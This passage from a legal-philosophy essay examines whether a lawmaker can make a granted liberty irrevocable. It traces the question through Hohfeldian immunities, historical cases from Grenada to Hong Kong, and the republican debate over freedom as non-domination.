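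Some lawyers have taken positions in between. The 2015 article *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* notes that the English jurist A. V. Dicey thought Parliament could conceivably abdicate, but only by giving up its power completely. Others hold that Parliament can't limit which laws its successors make, but can change the procedure they must follow.

### A rule that governs its own amendment

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that a supreme lawmaking rule could be used to change itself. Suppose that G's power comes from a charter that G alone may amend. To protect H, G signs a decree changing the amendment rule so that H must also agree. Following the version of Ross's argument in Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, the reasoning behind the change is:

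1. The charter may be amended by G's signed decree, and only in that way.
2. G has signed a decree under which the charter may be amended by G and H together, and only in that way.
3. So the charter may be amended by G and H together, and only in that way.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which can't happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. Ross inferred that a rule can't authorise its own replacement.

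If this were right, G couldn't use the amendment rule to give H a veto. But if the charter had given H a veto from the start, G and H couldn't use the rule to remove it either. Ross's puzzle would therefore make any supreme amendment rule permanent, whomever it favoured, whereas Hobbes's argument is for keeping power in the sovereign's hands.

The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin replied that "the charter" refers to the charter before G's decree in the first line and the charter after it in the last, so the two lines don't conflict. Ratti objects that this assumes the new rule has replaced the old one. That would follow only if the legal system gave priority to later rules or the decree expressly repealed the earlier one. G could meet the objection by adding a sentence to the decree that repeals the earlier rule.

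Suber reports Ross's further answer that, even if the two rules are never in force together, the new one gets its authority from the old one, and a deduction fails if one of its premises stops being true halfway through. This is a problem only if changing the law is a kind of deduction, and it seems more like giving something away. A man must own a watch to give it to his son, and he no longer owns it afterwards, but the gift involves no contradiction.

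Ross accepted that constitutions do change their amendment rules, and explained this by an unwritten higher rule that authorises the change and can't itself be changed. Suber considers this higher rule a fiction. He thinks the contradiction remains but doesn't matter legally. By his count, 47 American states have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes.

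Ross also held that sentences that refer to themselves are meaningless, which would be a problem for a decree protecting both H's permission and the decree itself. Hart replied that a clause such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" is meaningful because it also refers to other things. Suber thinks Hart was clearly right, and Ross later narrowed his objection.

### Four ways to give up a power

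G could try to give up the power to revoke by forbidding itself to use it, making revocation harder, handing the power to someone else, or ending the office that holds it. These acts differ in who can later restore G's original position.

| What G does | G's power to revoke afterwards | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids itself to revoke | G still has it, but also has a duty not to use it. | G, by repealing the ban |
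| Requires a council's consent to any revocation | G can revoke only with the council. | G and the council, or G alone if an ordinary decree can repeal the requirement |
| Hands the power to someone else | G has none after an outright transfer, but keeps it after a mere delegation. | The new holder, by returning the power, or G if it only delegated |
| Ends the office that holds the power | Nobody has it. | Anyone with the power to re-create the office |

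A ban has the same weakness as a promise, and G can also repeal it first and then revoke without breaching anything.

Requiring a council's consent gives H more protection, because a revocation by G alone would now be invalid. But G must also be unable to repeal the requirement alone. In Rong and Ding's notation, H's immunity, ¬◇[G]Xφ, can hold while ◇[G]X◇[G]Xφ is also true, meaning that G can now give itself the power to revoke at the next step. G could then end H's liberty with two decrees, one repealing the consent requirement and one revoking the liberty.

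Bodin distinguished between giving a power away and lending it. He thought that someone who lends power remains its owner, however much he lends and for however long. The Senate of Milan could confirm or annul the laws of the king of Spain, and nobody could appeal its decisions, but the king could still take this power back. Before Henry became king of Poland, his brother Charles IX of France granted him enormous authority as lieutenant general, but only "So long as it shall stand with our good pleasure". But if a people gives someone all its power without conditions, and not merely as its officer, Bodin thought that it has given up its sovereignty.

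If G gives away the power to revoke H's permission, H gains an immunity against G but has a liability to the new holder. H would be much safer if the new holder were an independent court that could revoke the permission only for serious crimes, but hardly safer if it were G's brother.

Ending an office can also give H less protection than it seems to. If G closes the department that licenses newspapers but remains the territory's lawmaker, G can open another next week. If G abolishes the supreme office itself, no lawmaker remains to revoke H's permission, but there may be nobody to protect H's printing works from R. If the people later set up a new government, its officials may not accept G's last decree as binding.

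Bodin, Hobbes and Dicey all allowed that a sovereign could give up sovereignty altogether. H wants G to give up only one power and keep the rest. But in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that a grant of liberty is void if it leaves the sovereign unable to protect the subjects, unless the sovereign directly renounces or transfers sovereignty. His reason was that a sovereign who wanted to abdicate could have said so openly. That is a sensible way to read an ambiguous grant, but it doesn't show that G can't give up a single power in plain words. On Hart's account, a sovereign with self-embracing power could do that.

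### Whether a rule can confer an immunity

David Duarte (2024), in *Immunities as Mere Propositions About the Law*, raises a different objection, which would apply to any lawmaker, not only a supreme one. He argues that law consists of norms, so every legal position must come from a norm. A power exists because a norm confers it, but a person lacks a power simply because no norm has conferred it on them. An immunity is the correlative of this lack, so on Duarte's view it is not a legal position.

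Duarte illustrates this with an official called Philetas. If the law provides that "Philetas is competent on sheep", he has the power to make rules about sheep. Suppose instead that he has never had this power, and a lawmaker enacts that he has no competence on sheep. This changes nothing, because he already lacked the power, so the enactment only describes the law even though it looks like a norm.

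An obvious objection is that a liberty is also an absence, the absence of a duty. Duarte answers that a person who has no duty to refrain from an act is free to do it, even if no norm mentions the act. He thinks nothing comparable follows from the absence of a power. If Philetas has no power over sheep, the shepherds have no legal position towards him.

But Duarte accepts that a norm can take away a power that somebody already has. If Philetas has the power to make rules about sheep and goats, and the lawmaker then limits him to sheep, the law has changed, because he can no longer make rules for the goatherds. Duarte says the goatherds have lost a liability without gaining an immunity. For Hohfeld, however, freedom from that liability was an immunity. The goatherds are equally safe from Philetas on either description, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a legal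 position.

The disagreement is more substantial when a constitution protects a freedom against the legislature. Duarte thinks the protections in the First Amendment to the US Constitution, often called immunities, are really bans on using a power, which give the legislature a duty and citizens a matching claim. Ivana Tucak (2018), in *Hohfeld's Concept of Immunity*, defends the more usual view that the legislature lacks the power to restrict such freedoms. Drawing on earlier writers, she explains that an act is unlawful if it breaches a duty, but invalid if the actor lacks the power to do it. She also cites the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who argued that the breach of a prohibition only partly explains what is wrong with a law restricting such a freedom.

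Duarte has a partial answer, because he doesn't think that having a power makes every use of it valid. If a higher norm forbids cruelty to animals, a rule by Philetas allowing the torture of sheep could be invalid even though he still has power over sheep. But that limit depends on a lawmaker above Philetas. G has nobody above it, so a ban on revoking H's permission would have to come from G itself.

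Suppose G decrees that "H may publish, and this permission is irrevocable". If "irrevocable" only forbids G to revoke the permission, then on both Tucak's and Duarte's views H has a claim and G keeps the power to revoke. If it removes that power, Tucak would say that H has gained an immunity, and Duarte would say that H has lost a liability, but they would agree that a later attempt by G to revoke has no effect. If R, who never had any power over H's permission, declared it irrevocable, the declaration would change nothing on either view.

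Duarte points out that one person's lack of a power never prevents another norm from conferring that power on someone else. Even if G's decree removes G's power to revoke, a later law could give that power to a new censor. To be safe from this, H needs an assurance that nobody can make such a law. But G can make one if G remains the only lawmaker and its power is continuing.

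## Which liberties granted by states have proved irrevocable, and which have not?

So far, G has faced no court, council or other government in the territory that can contradict it, but real grantors often do. In 1774 English judges stopped George III from taxing a Caribbean island by decree after he had granted it an assembly, and in 1812 the US Supreme Court stopped New Jersey from repealing a tax exemption. No court has stopped China's legislature from narrowing the freedoms it granted to Hong Kong. Plausibly, a liberty is immune from revocation where somebody outside the grantor's control can refuse to give effect to the revocation.

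Much of what states grant is more than a liberty in Hohfeld's strict sense. An assembly has powers, and a tax exemption is itself an immunity. But anyone who receives such a grant has the same worry as H, that the state can take it back.

### An assembly for Grenada

Britain captured Grenada from France in 1762. *The Case of the Island of Grenada* (State Trial Proceedings, 1774) includes the surrender terms, which let the inhabitants keep their existing laws only until the king decided otherwise. They had also asked to pay him no duties beyond those they had paid the French king. The British replied that the inhabitants would have the same privileges as his subjects in the Leeward Islands.

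George III then offered more, partly to attract settlers. In October 1763 he proclaimed that the governors of his new colonies would be able to call assemblies, and in April 1764 he gave Grenada's governor that power by letters patent, a formal grant under the royal seal. In July, before any assembly had met, he issued further letters patent that put a 4.5% duty on the island's exports. Alexander Campbell, a planter, paid the duty and sued the collector, William Hall, to get his money back.

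Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, gave judgment for Campbell on 28 November 1774. *Lord Mansfield's speech in giving the judgment of the Court of King's-Bench*, a barrister's transcript published in a corrected edition by 1775, records his reasoning. Mansfield accepted that the king alone could make laws for a conquered country, and could have taxed Grenada before he promised it an assembly. But he held that the king had "immediately and irrecoverably" granted the power to make the island's laws to an assembly acting with the governor and council, so the July letters patent came too late. The grant had given Campbell and his neighbours an immunity against taxation by royal decree.

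The immunity depended on the wording of the king's grant. According to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a constitutional history of the British colonies, the Crown could have kept the power to recall an assembly by reserving it in the document that created the assembly. The book contrasts Grenada with Cape Breton, which had only a governor and council from 1784 to 1820. Cape Breton's inhabitants had no claim to remain a separate province when the Crown merged it into Nova Scotia.

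*Responsible government in the Dominions* describes Mansfield's decision as good policy resting on "no very intelligible ground of law", because one would naturally expect a king who can grant a favour to be able to withdraw it. This is Hobbes's argument again, but Hobbes was writing about a supreme lawmaker, and Mansfield didn't think the king was one when he acted alone. In *Campbell v Hall*, Mansfield described the king's power over a conquered country as "subordinate to his own authority in Parliament". The king could not, for instance, exempt anyone there from Parliament's power. A subordinate lawmaker can lose a power without raising any puzzle about omnipotence.

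Grenada therefore had no immunity against Parliament, which could still tax the island, as could the island's own assembly. This mattered in 1774, when Parliament was insisting on its authority to tax the American colonies. The judges were also in a better position to refuse the king than to refuse Parliament, because under the Act of Settlement of 1701 the king could not dismiss judges at will, but the two Houses of Parliament could ask him to remove one.

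### Untaxed land in New Jersey

In 1758 the Delaware Indians agreed to give up their claims to land in the south of the colony of New Jersey in return for a tract where they could live. The colonial legislature wrote in its Act that it wanted the Delaware to have "a lasting monument of the justice and tenderness of this colony", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Given v. Wright* (1886). Commissioners paid £740 for about 3,000 acres with a cedar swamp and a sawmill, and a band of about sixty people moved there. The Act prohibited them from selling or leasing the land and provided that it "shall not hereafter be subject to any tax".

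By 1801 the Delaware wanted to join relatives in New York, and the legislature let commissioners sell the land for them. Neither the Act authorising the sale nor the deeds to the buyers mentioned the land's tax exemption. In 1804, after the sale, the legislature repealed the exemption and local assessors taxed the new owners.

New Jersey's judges upheld the tax. They reasoned that the exemption was meant to protect a permanent home for the Delaware and had no purpose once others owned the land outright. In *State v. Wilson* (1807), Justice Pennington remarked that the Indians had the value of the land and made no complaint.

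The buyers then went to the US Supreme Court. The Contract Clause of the federal Constitution forbids any state to pass a "law impairing the obligation of contracts". In *New Jersey v. Wilson* (1812), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the bargain of 1758 was a contract and that the repeal was void. He thought the exemption belonged to the land and not to the Delaware personally, because that would raise the price if they ever sold. New Jersey could have made them give up the exemption as a condition of selling, but it hadn't. The encyclopedia entry *New Jersey v. Wilson* calls the ruling a "breathtaking expansion" of the Contract Clause.

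This case supports the hypothesis better than Grenada's does, because two sets of judges considered the same repeal. The granting state's own judges enforced it, but the U.S. Supreme Court, which was not part of that state, refused to. However, the state judges may simply have had a good argument. When the dispute returned in 1886, the Supreme Court said it might have given their reasoning "a great deal of weight" if the question had been new, but that too many later cases now relied on Marshall's decision.

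A holder can easily lose a tax exemption. In *Morgan v. Louisiana* (1876), which Hohfeld cited, the Supreme Court held that a railroad's exemption did not pass to the buyer at a foreclosure sale because it was personal to the company. A Texas court later treated another railroad's exemption as part of the property, so it would pass to any buyer. Both courts accepted that the state had granted an immunity, but they had to decide who held it.

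The owners of the New Jersey land lost their exemption without any valid repeal. From about 1814, within a few years of Marshall's judgment, they paid the tax every year without objecting. When some owners challenged an assessment in 1876, the Supreme Court held that sixty years of payment was conclusive evidence that earlier owners had surrendered the exemption.

### A lottery in Mississippi

In 1867 the Mississippi legislature chartered a company called the Mississippi Agricultural and Manufacturing Aid Society. The charter allowed it to distribute land, books, paintings and other prizes "by lot, chance, or otherwise" for twenty-five years, which made it a lottery. The company paid $5,000 to the state for its university, and agreed to pay $1,000 a year and half a per cent of its ticket receipts. Two years later Mississippi's voters ratified a constitution that banned lotteries, including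 existing ones. When the company carried on, the attorney general went to court to close it, though he admitted that it had kept every condition of its charter.

The company had paid for a grant with a fixed period, so it seemed at least as well protected as the New Jersey landowners. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that the charter was only a licence, which the state could end at any time. He didn't doubt that its wording was strong enough to bind the state for twenty-five years, but he held that the legislature had no power to make such a promise. No legislature can sell its successors' discretion over public health and morals, he wrote ("The people themselves cannot do it, much less their servants"), because governments exist partly to protect them.

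In Hohfeld's terms, Mississippi was under a disability because it could not give the company an immunity. Its legislature's power over public morals was roughly what Hart called continuing omnipotence.

Waite argued that a state could nevertheless give up the power to tax someone, because taxation pays for government but is not part of governing. In his view, a state may sell a little of its taxing power for the public good, but selling all of it would be abdication. The distinction is thin, since deciding whom to tax looks very much like governing. Waite himself noted that the Court had protected tax exemptions only over strong opposition, and he conceded that nobody had fully defined the power to protect health and morals.

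That vagueness is a risk for anyone with a grant. Waite wrote that anyone who accepts a lottery charter does so on the understanding that the people may take it back "whether it be paid for or not". The U.S. Supreme Court went further in an 1897 Kentucky case, holding that a lottery grant was "simply a gratuity and license" rather than a contract. If judges put newspapers in the same class as lotteries, H could pay for a twenty-five-year permission and still lose it the following year.

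### The Dominions and the British Parliament

Until 1931 the British Parliament could legislate for the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire such as Canada, Australia and South Africa, and its laws overrode theirs. That year, in section 4 of the Statute of Westminster, Parliament provided that none of its future Acts would become part of a Dominion's law unless the Act expressly declared that the Dominion had "requested, and consented to" it. Under section 2, a Dominion's own laws would no longer be void for conflicting with British ones.

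Parliament was the supreme lawmaker, so Bodin and Hobbes would have said that it could repeal the statute. Judges have discussed in several cases whether it could, but Parliament has never tried to repeal it.

In *British Coal Corporation v The King* (1935), the Privy Council, the empire's final court of appeal in London, upheld a Canadian law that abolished criminal appeals to it. It had held an earlier Canadian ban invalid in 1926 because the ban conflicted with British statutes, but Canada enacted the ban again after 1931. Viscount Sankey said that Parliament could still repeal section 4 of the Statute of Westminster "as a matter of abstract law", but that this was "theory and has no relation to realities".

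South Africa's highest court put it more strongly in *Ndlwana v Hofmeyr* (1937): "Freedom once conferred cannot be revoked." This freedom belonged to the South African Parliament, whose members were all white. Parliament had used it to move Black voters in the Cape, including Ndlwana, from the common electoral roll to a separate one. Ndlwana argued that Parliament had followed the wrong procedure, and the court replied that a sovereign parliament could choose its own. South Africa's immunity against Britain thus left Ndlwana less protected from the South African government.

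Fifteen years later, in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952), the same court reversed its position and held that Parliament still needed a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together to remove voters from the common roll because of their race. It struck down an Act, passed by ordinary majorities, that had removed Coloured voters, as South African law classified people of mixed descent. The government responded by creating a "High Court of Parliament", made up of members of parliament, to overrule the judges, who struck that down too. The government then enlarged both the court and the Senate, which gave it the two-thirds majority it needed to remove the voters. In 1957 the enlarged court upheld the removal, with one judge dissenting. The voters had been protected for about four years because people outside the government could block their removal, and they lost that protection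 when the government changed the membership of the court and the Senate.

English judges have been less willing to say that the British Parliament has lost its power. In *Blackburn v Attorney General* (1971), a man asked the Court of Appeal to declare that Britain could not lawfully join the European Common Market, because joining would permanently surrender part of Parliament's sovereignty. Lord Denning drew a comparison with the Dominions, saying that "Freedom once given cannot be taken away" and "Legal theory must give way to practical politics." But the court dismissed the claim because Britain had not yet signed a treaty, so his remarks did not settle the question. Lord Justice Salmon said that Parliament could enact, amend or repeal any legislation it pleased.

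In *Manuel v Attorney General* (1982), Canadian Indian chiefs argued that the Canada Act 1982, which gave Canada full control of its constitution, was invalid because the Indian nations had not consented to it. Sir Robert Megarry, the first judge to hear the case, said that an English court must apply every Act of Parliament. He accepted that repealing an independence Act would not make a country dependent again, because "what is done is done". Britain had given the North Sea island of Heligoland to Germany under an Act of 1890, and nobody supposed that it became British again when Parliament repealed the Act in 1953. But he thought that if Parliament passed a new Act for an independent country, English courts would have to treat it as law in that country, even if nobody there obeyed it.

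The Court of Appeal also rejected the chiefs' claim, but on a narrower ground. It was willing to assume that section 4 bound Parliament, but the section required only that an Act *declare* that a Dominion had requested and consented to it. The Canada Act contained this declaration, and a court following that reasoning would not ask whether it was true.

So whether Canada has a legal immunity may depend on which country's courts decide. On Megarry's view, an English judge would have to apply a British Act taking back Canada's independence, while a Canadian judge would surely refuse. Canada also has a practical immunity, meaning that Britain cannot in fact take away its independence, even if English law allows it. Britain would need Canadian judges, police and tax collectors, whom it does not control, to carry out its orders.

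### Powers that tribes never received from Congress

US law treats the self-government of American Indian tribes as less secure than some liberties that governments have granted, even though the tribes governed themselves long before the United States existed. A liberty's origin therefore does not determine whether a government can revoke it.

In 1867 the Kiowa and Comanche agreed by treaty to live on a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Under the treaty, no later surrender of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1900 Congress opened the reservation to settlers under an agreement which, according to the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf, had too few signatures and rested on fraud. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court declined to examine either allegation. It held that Congress had "plenary", or full, authority over the tribes and could override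 a treaty with them by passing a later law. The consent requirement therefore protected the tribes no more than G's promise to consult a council protects anyone when G can abolish the requirement by decree.

In *United States v. Wheeler* (1978), federal prosecutors charged a member of the Navajo Tribe with rape after a tribal court had convicted him of lesser offences over the same incident. He argued that this was double jeopardy, a second prosecution for the same offence by the same government. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Navajo punished their own members under an authority they had always had, not one that Congress had delegated to them. Yet the Court also wrote that tribal sovereignty "exists only at the sufferance of Congress and is subject to complete defeasance", meaning that Congress can end it altogether.

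A dispute over taxes in Oklahoma provides the contrast. Congress wanted to divide the land that the Choctaw and Chickasaw held in common, which many of them strongly opposed. An 1898 law offered each member a separate plot that would be "non-taxable" for up to twenty-one years while the original owner kept it. Members who accepted gave up their claims to the rest of the tribal land. In 1908, a few months after Oklahoma became a state, Congress made much of this land taxable. About eight thousand landowners sued the state officials who tried to collect the taxes.

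Oklahoma's highest court called the exemption a gift that Congress could withdraw. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Choate v. Trapp* (1912). Justice Joseph Lamar accepted that Congress could repeal a treaty or a law about tribal property whenever it wished, but he wrote that it could not destroy rights that individuals had already acquired under the law. He reasoned that the exemption was now each owner's private property, and that the Fifth Amendment protected it as fully as the land. He also said that courts should read doubtful wording in favour of Indians, although they normally read tax exemptions narrowly.

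Congress could not repeal the tax exemption it had granted, but it could end the Navajo's power to govern themselves, which it had never granted. The cases differ in what power Congress still had, and the origin of each position tells us little about that. A tribe's lawyers still have good reason to argue about origins, since Wheeler's case was decided on that basis, but winning that argument did not give the Navajo an immunity.

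*Choate v. Trapp* also shows that officials can disregard an exemption before a court upholds it. Officials in one Oklahoma county knew about the litigation but taxed the exempt land while it was under way, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ward v. Board of County Commissioners of Love County* (1920). In *Ward*, the Court ordered the county to repay the money, eight years after confirming the exemption in *Choate*.

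Later rulings have made Congress's power over tribes harder to use but have not removed it. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Court held that the government owed the Sioux compensation for taking the Black Hills in 1877. It also rejected the idea from Lone Wolf's case that judges must simply presume Congress acted in good faith. The ruling did not return the land, and the Sioux have refused the payment.

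In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court held that the Creek reservation still existed for purposes of federal criminal law, even though Oklahoma had ignored it for about a century. "If Congress wishes to withdraw its promises, it must say so," Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote. Decades of state prosecutions therefore did not end the reservation, whereas the New Jersey landowners had lost their exemption by paying tax for decades. Under Gorsuch's rule, Congress can still withdraw its promises to a tribe if it says so plainly.

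The Court has since ruled both against and in favor of tribal interests. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), it allowed states to prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations, which increased state authority there. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), it upheld a federal law that gives Indian families priority in adopting Indian children. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in that case that Congress's power over Indian affairs is plenary but not absolute, though she did not say that tribes are immune from it.

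### Hong Kong's fifty years

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997. China declared that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy, its own final court, and freedoms including speech and the press, and that these policies would remain unchanged for fifty years. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, put them into a Basic Law, which it passed in 1990. Under article 5, Hong Kong's capitalist system and way of life "shall remain unchanged for 50 years".

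The Basic Law appears to put the Congress under a disability. Article 159 gives it the power to amend the law, but no amendment may contravene China's "established basic policies" on Hong Kong. If a Hong Kong court could strike down an amendment for breaking this rule, the territory's residents would have an immunity much like that of the New Jersey landowners.

Article 158 prevents this by giving the final power to interpret the Basic Law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that acts for the Congress between its annual sessions. Hong Kong's courts may interpret the law when they decide cases, but they must follow any interpretation the Standing Committee has issued. The institution that made the grant therefore decides what the grant means.

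In January 1999, in a case about mainland-born children of Hong Kong residents, Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal said that it could declare an act of the National People's Congress invalid if the act was inconsistent with the Basic Law. After Beijing protested, the court accepted in a February clarification that it could not question the authority of the Congress or its Standing Committee to act under the Basic Law. In June the Standing Committee replaced the court's reading of the disputed articles with its own. The court accepted this in December, although people who had already won their cases kept what they had won.

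In a 2014 white paper, the Chinese government stated that Hong Kong's autonomy "comes solely from the authorization by the central leadership" and that the territory had no residual powers beyond those Beijing had given it. This was a fairly accurate description of articles 158 and 159, though many people in Hong Kong read it as a threat.

Article 23 of the Basic Law left Hong Kong to pass its own laws against offences such as treason and subversion. Its government tried in 2003 and gave up after mass protests. In June 2020, a year after larger protests over a different bill, the Standing Committee itself passed a national security law for Hong Kong. The law created offences of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. It also overrides inconsistent local laws, lets the chief executive choose which judges may hear security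 cases, and gives the Standing Committee the final say on its meaning.

Jimmy Lai, who founded the newspaper *Apple Daily*, was one of the first people to go to the Court of Final Appeal over the new law. In *HKSAR v Lai Chee Ying* (2021), a case about his bail, the court held that it had no power to declare any part of the law invalid for conflicting with the Basic Law or with human rights guarantees. That June, police arrested the paper's senior staff, the authorities froze its assets, and it closed within days. Judges convicted Lai of collusion and sedition in December 2025 and sentenced him to twenty years in prison in February 2026.

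The Chinese government denies that it has revoked anything. It argues that national security was always its responsibility, and the 2020 law commits Hong Kong to protecting freedom of speech and of the press. The Basic Law's guarantees also remain in force. The fifty years run until 2047, and Xi Jinping has said that China has no reason to change the system. But if the Standing Committee decides both what those guarantees mean and what the security law requires, it can greatly narrow a freedom without repealing the guarantee that protects it.

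Britain has said since 2021 that China is in continuing breach of the Joint Declaration. But the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes, and Britain cannot take China to the International Court of Justice without China's consent. Britain offered many Hong Kong residents a new route to live in the United Kingdom, but it could not stop the security law from applying in Hong Kong.

### Who could refuse

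The table sets out who, if anyone, was in a position to refuse in each dispute, as the hypothesis requires.

| What the holder had | Who could try to take it away | Who could refuse to give this effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada's assembly | The king, acting alone | English judges he could not freely dismiss | They refused. |
| Tax exemption in New Jersey | The state legislature | The US Supreme Court | It refused. |
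| Lottery charter in Mississippi | The state's voters and legislature | The US Supreme Court | It let the state close the lottery. |
| Self-government of the Dominions | The British Parliament | Judges and officials in each Dominion | Parliament never tried. |
| Kiowa and Comanche reservation | Congress | The US Supreme Court | It let Congress open the land. |
| Tax exemption in Oklahoma | Congress | The US Supreme Court | It refused. |
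| Freedoms in Hong Kong | China's legislature | No court with final authority | Hong Kong's courts applied the security law. |

The hypothesis is too simple, because independent judges heard both Mississippi's case and Lone Wolf's and still let the government withdraw what it had granted. To refuse, they needed a legal rule that allowed it as well as their independence. Payment doesn't explain why some grants were protected and others weren't, since the lottery company had paid Mississippi, and the Kiowa and Comanche had given up other land in their treaty. The Supreme Court protected grants that it regarded as private property but let governments revoke grants when it thought they were exercising governmental powers, an approach that makes a landowner's tax exemption safer than a people's power to rule itself.

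All seven rows fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, that an outsider who can refuse is necessary for an immunity but not enough to create one. Seven disputes can't prove this, particularly as Parliament never tested the Dominions. In both the New Jersey and Oklahoma cases, the state's own judges approved the tax and federal judges rejected it, so it made a practical difference that the people deciding did not belong to the government collecting the money. These cases therefore add something to what is true by definition, that a revocation has worked if every court and official enforces it.

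Institutions can also lose their independence, as Coloured voters in South Africa found when the government enlarged the country's highest court and the Senate. That independence depends on people holding particular jobs, and a government could in future replace many of them with AI systems.

None of these outsiders made a liberty safe from everyone, either. Even the New Jersey landowners relied on a clause of the Constitution that the country could have removed by amendment.

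## Is a person free if the liberty could be revoked but never is?

Most of the disputes over state grants began when a government tried to revoke a grant, but many grantors never try. Suppose H publishes a newspaper for thirty years under G's revocable permission, prints whatever H likes, and retires without any complaint from G. H had a liberty the whole time but no immunity. Political philosophers disagree about whether H was free.

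### The slave of a kind master

On the republican view, which goes back to ancient Rome, H was not free. Philip Pettit's *Freedom as Antipower* (1996) helped revive this view. Pettit contrasts the Roman *liber*, or free person, with the *servus*, or slave, and describes freedom as not being subject to another person's arbitrary power. "Arbitrary" means unchecked, so even a wise and gentle ruler can have arbitrary power. Pettit later called this freedom "non-domination".

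The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, calls him the "lucky slave" and explains how Pettit uses him to argue against the view that freedom is the absence of interference. Nobody interferes with the lucky slave, so on that view he is free. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because slavery is the clearest case of unfreedom.

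Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, develops the point from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's comparison of a person's options to doors. Berlin thought that a free person needs every door to be open, even those they don't want to go through, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit agrees but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will. Otherwise, people could make themselves free by charming the doorkeeper, which he finds no more believable than the contented prisoner's freedom.

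Thirty years later, Pettit still holds this view. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker speak freely at election time. Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty, because the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. H is in the same position, because H could exercise the liberty without interference but it could always have been revoked.

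### The probability of interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who also defends Hohfeld's eight positions, give the opposite answer. Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, calls their view "pure negative freedom". On this view, other people make someone unfree to do something only by making it physically impossible, which includes being ready to stop the person if they try. G didn't stop H and wouldn't have, so H was free to publish. Kramer imagines a giant who could rule the nearby villagers but wants only to live alone in the hills. In Kramer's view, the giant's strength doesn't make the villagers any less free.

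This answer also fits ordinary language. Moen points out that people commonly think they are free to do what they actually do, and H published a newspaper for thirty years.

H could not have known at the start what G would do, so anyone judging H's freedom then would have to consider how likely G was to interfere. Carter and Kramer hold that people become freer as interference becomes less likely, according to Pala's *Non-domination Without Rights?* (2024). Republicans want to reduce other people's capacity to interfere, even when those people are unlikely to use it.

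Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that G will revoke the permission, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance that H's liberty lasts thirty years is then 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If the yearly chance of revocation were 0.1%, the liberty would have about a 97% chance of lasting that long.

On the probability account, a figure like this covers most of what H has reason to care about. H could use it to decide whether to buy a new press, for example, or to compare G's power with other dangers. A publisher who has a complete immunity against G, but faces a 1% chance each year that a gang will destroy the presses, also has a 74% chance of printing for thirty years. If the probability account is right, the immunity hasn't made that publisher any safer than H.

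A republican would ask how H keeps the yearly chance of revocation down to 1%. Perhaps H prints flattering portraits of G and drops any story about G's brother. If H started printing stories about the brother, the yearly chance might rise to 20%, and the paper would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

Carter and Kramer have a good reply to this. They measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to them, not by single actions. "Publish for ten years" and "publish for ten years while criticising G" are different combinations, and the second has a much lower chance of success. H's freedom is therefore smaller than the 1% figure suggests, and the probability account can explain why without mentioning domination. The account also explains why most slaves are very unfree, since few masters would let a slave do whatever he liked.

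If G would never revoke the permission, whatever H printed, the probability of revocation is zero, but a republican still objects. In his 2026 paper, Pettit separates two reasons for concern. One depends on how likely interference is. The other is that somebody already has the power to interfere, however unlikely they are to use it.

Suppose that in one territory G can close H's newspaper, and there is a 1% chance each year that G will. In another, nobody can currently close it, but there is a 1% chance each year that someone will seize power and close it. H has a 74% chance of staying in print for thirty years in either territory. On Pettit's account, however, H is dominated from the start in the first territory and only risks being dominated later in the second.

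This distinction is real, and it matters in practice if G can be flattered or offended, because H then has a reason to please G. It is harder to say what H loses if G is known to be indifferent to praise and criticism. H still lacks the standing to insist on publishing, which seems to be a loss, but Carter and Kramer could agree and still deny that it is a loss of freedom.

### Whether non-domination is an immunity

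If freedom requires that nobody be able to take H's liberty away, it overlaps a great deal with immunity. Either can still exist without the other, partly because Pettit uses "power" more broadly than Hohfeld did. An employer's ability to dismiss a worker is a power in Hohfeld's sense. A mugger's strength is only a physical power, but on Pettit's account the mugger can dominate too. Suppose G has no legal power to revoke H's permission but could burn down the printing works with impunity. H would have an immunity, but G would still dominate H.

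H could also be undominated without an immunity. As Moen explains, Pettit objects to a capacity to interfere "with impunity", meaning with few consequences for the person who interferes. A promise not to revoke could be enough if a court reliably enforced it, because G could no longer use the power without serious consequences. Hohfeld's distinction between a duty not to revoke and a disability therefore matters less to republicans than whether the protection works.

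Pettit also makes an exception for power controlled by the person subject to it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When he asks for the key and the friend makes him wait, the friend interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because the friend is following his instructions. If the friend kept the key on his own initiative, even out of kindness, that would be domination. H could similarly authorise an editor to suspend the newspaper for a day whenever H wrote something in a rage. H would have a liability towards the editor, but the editor would not dominate H.

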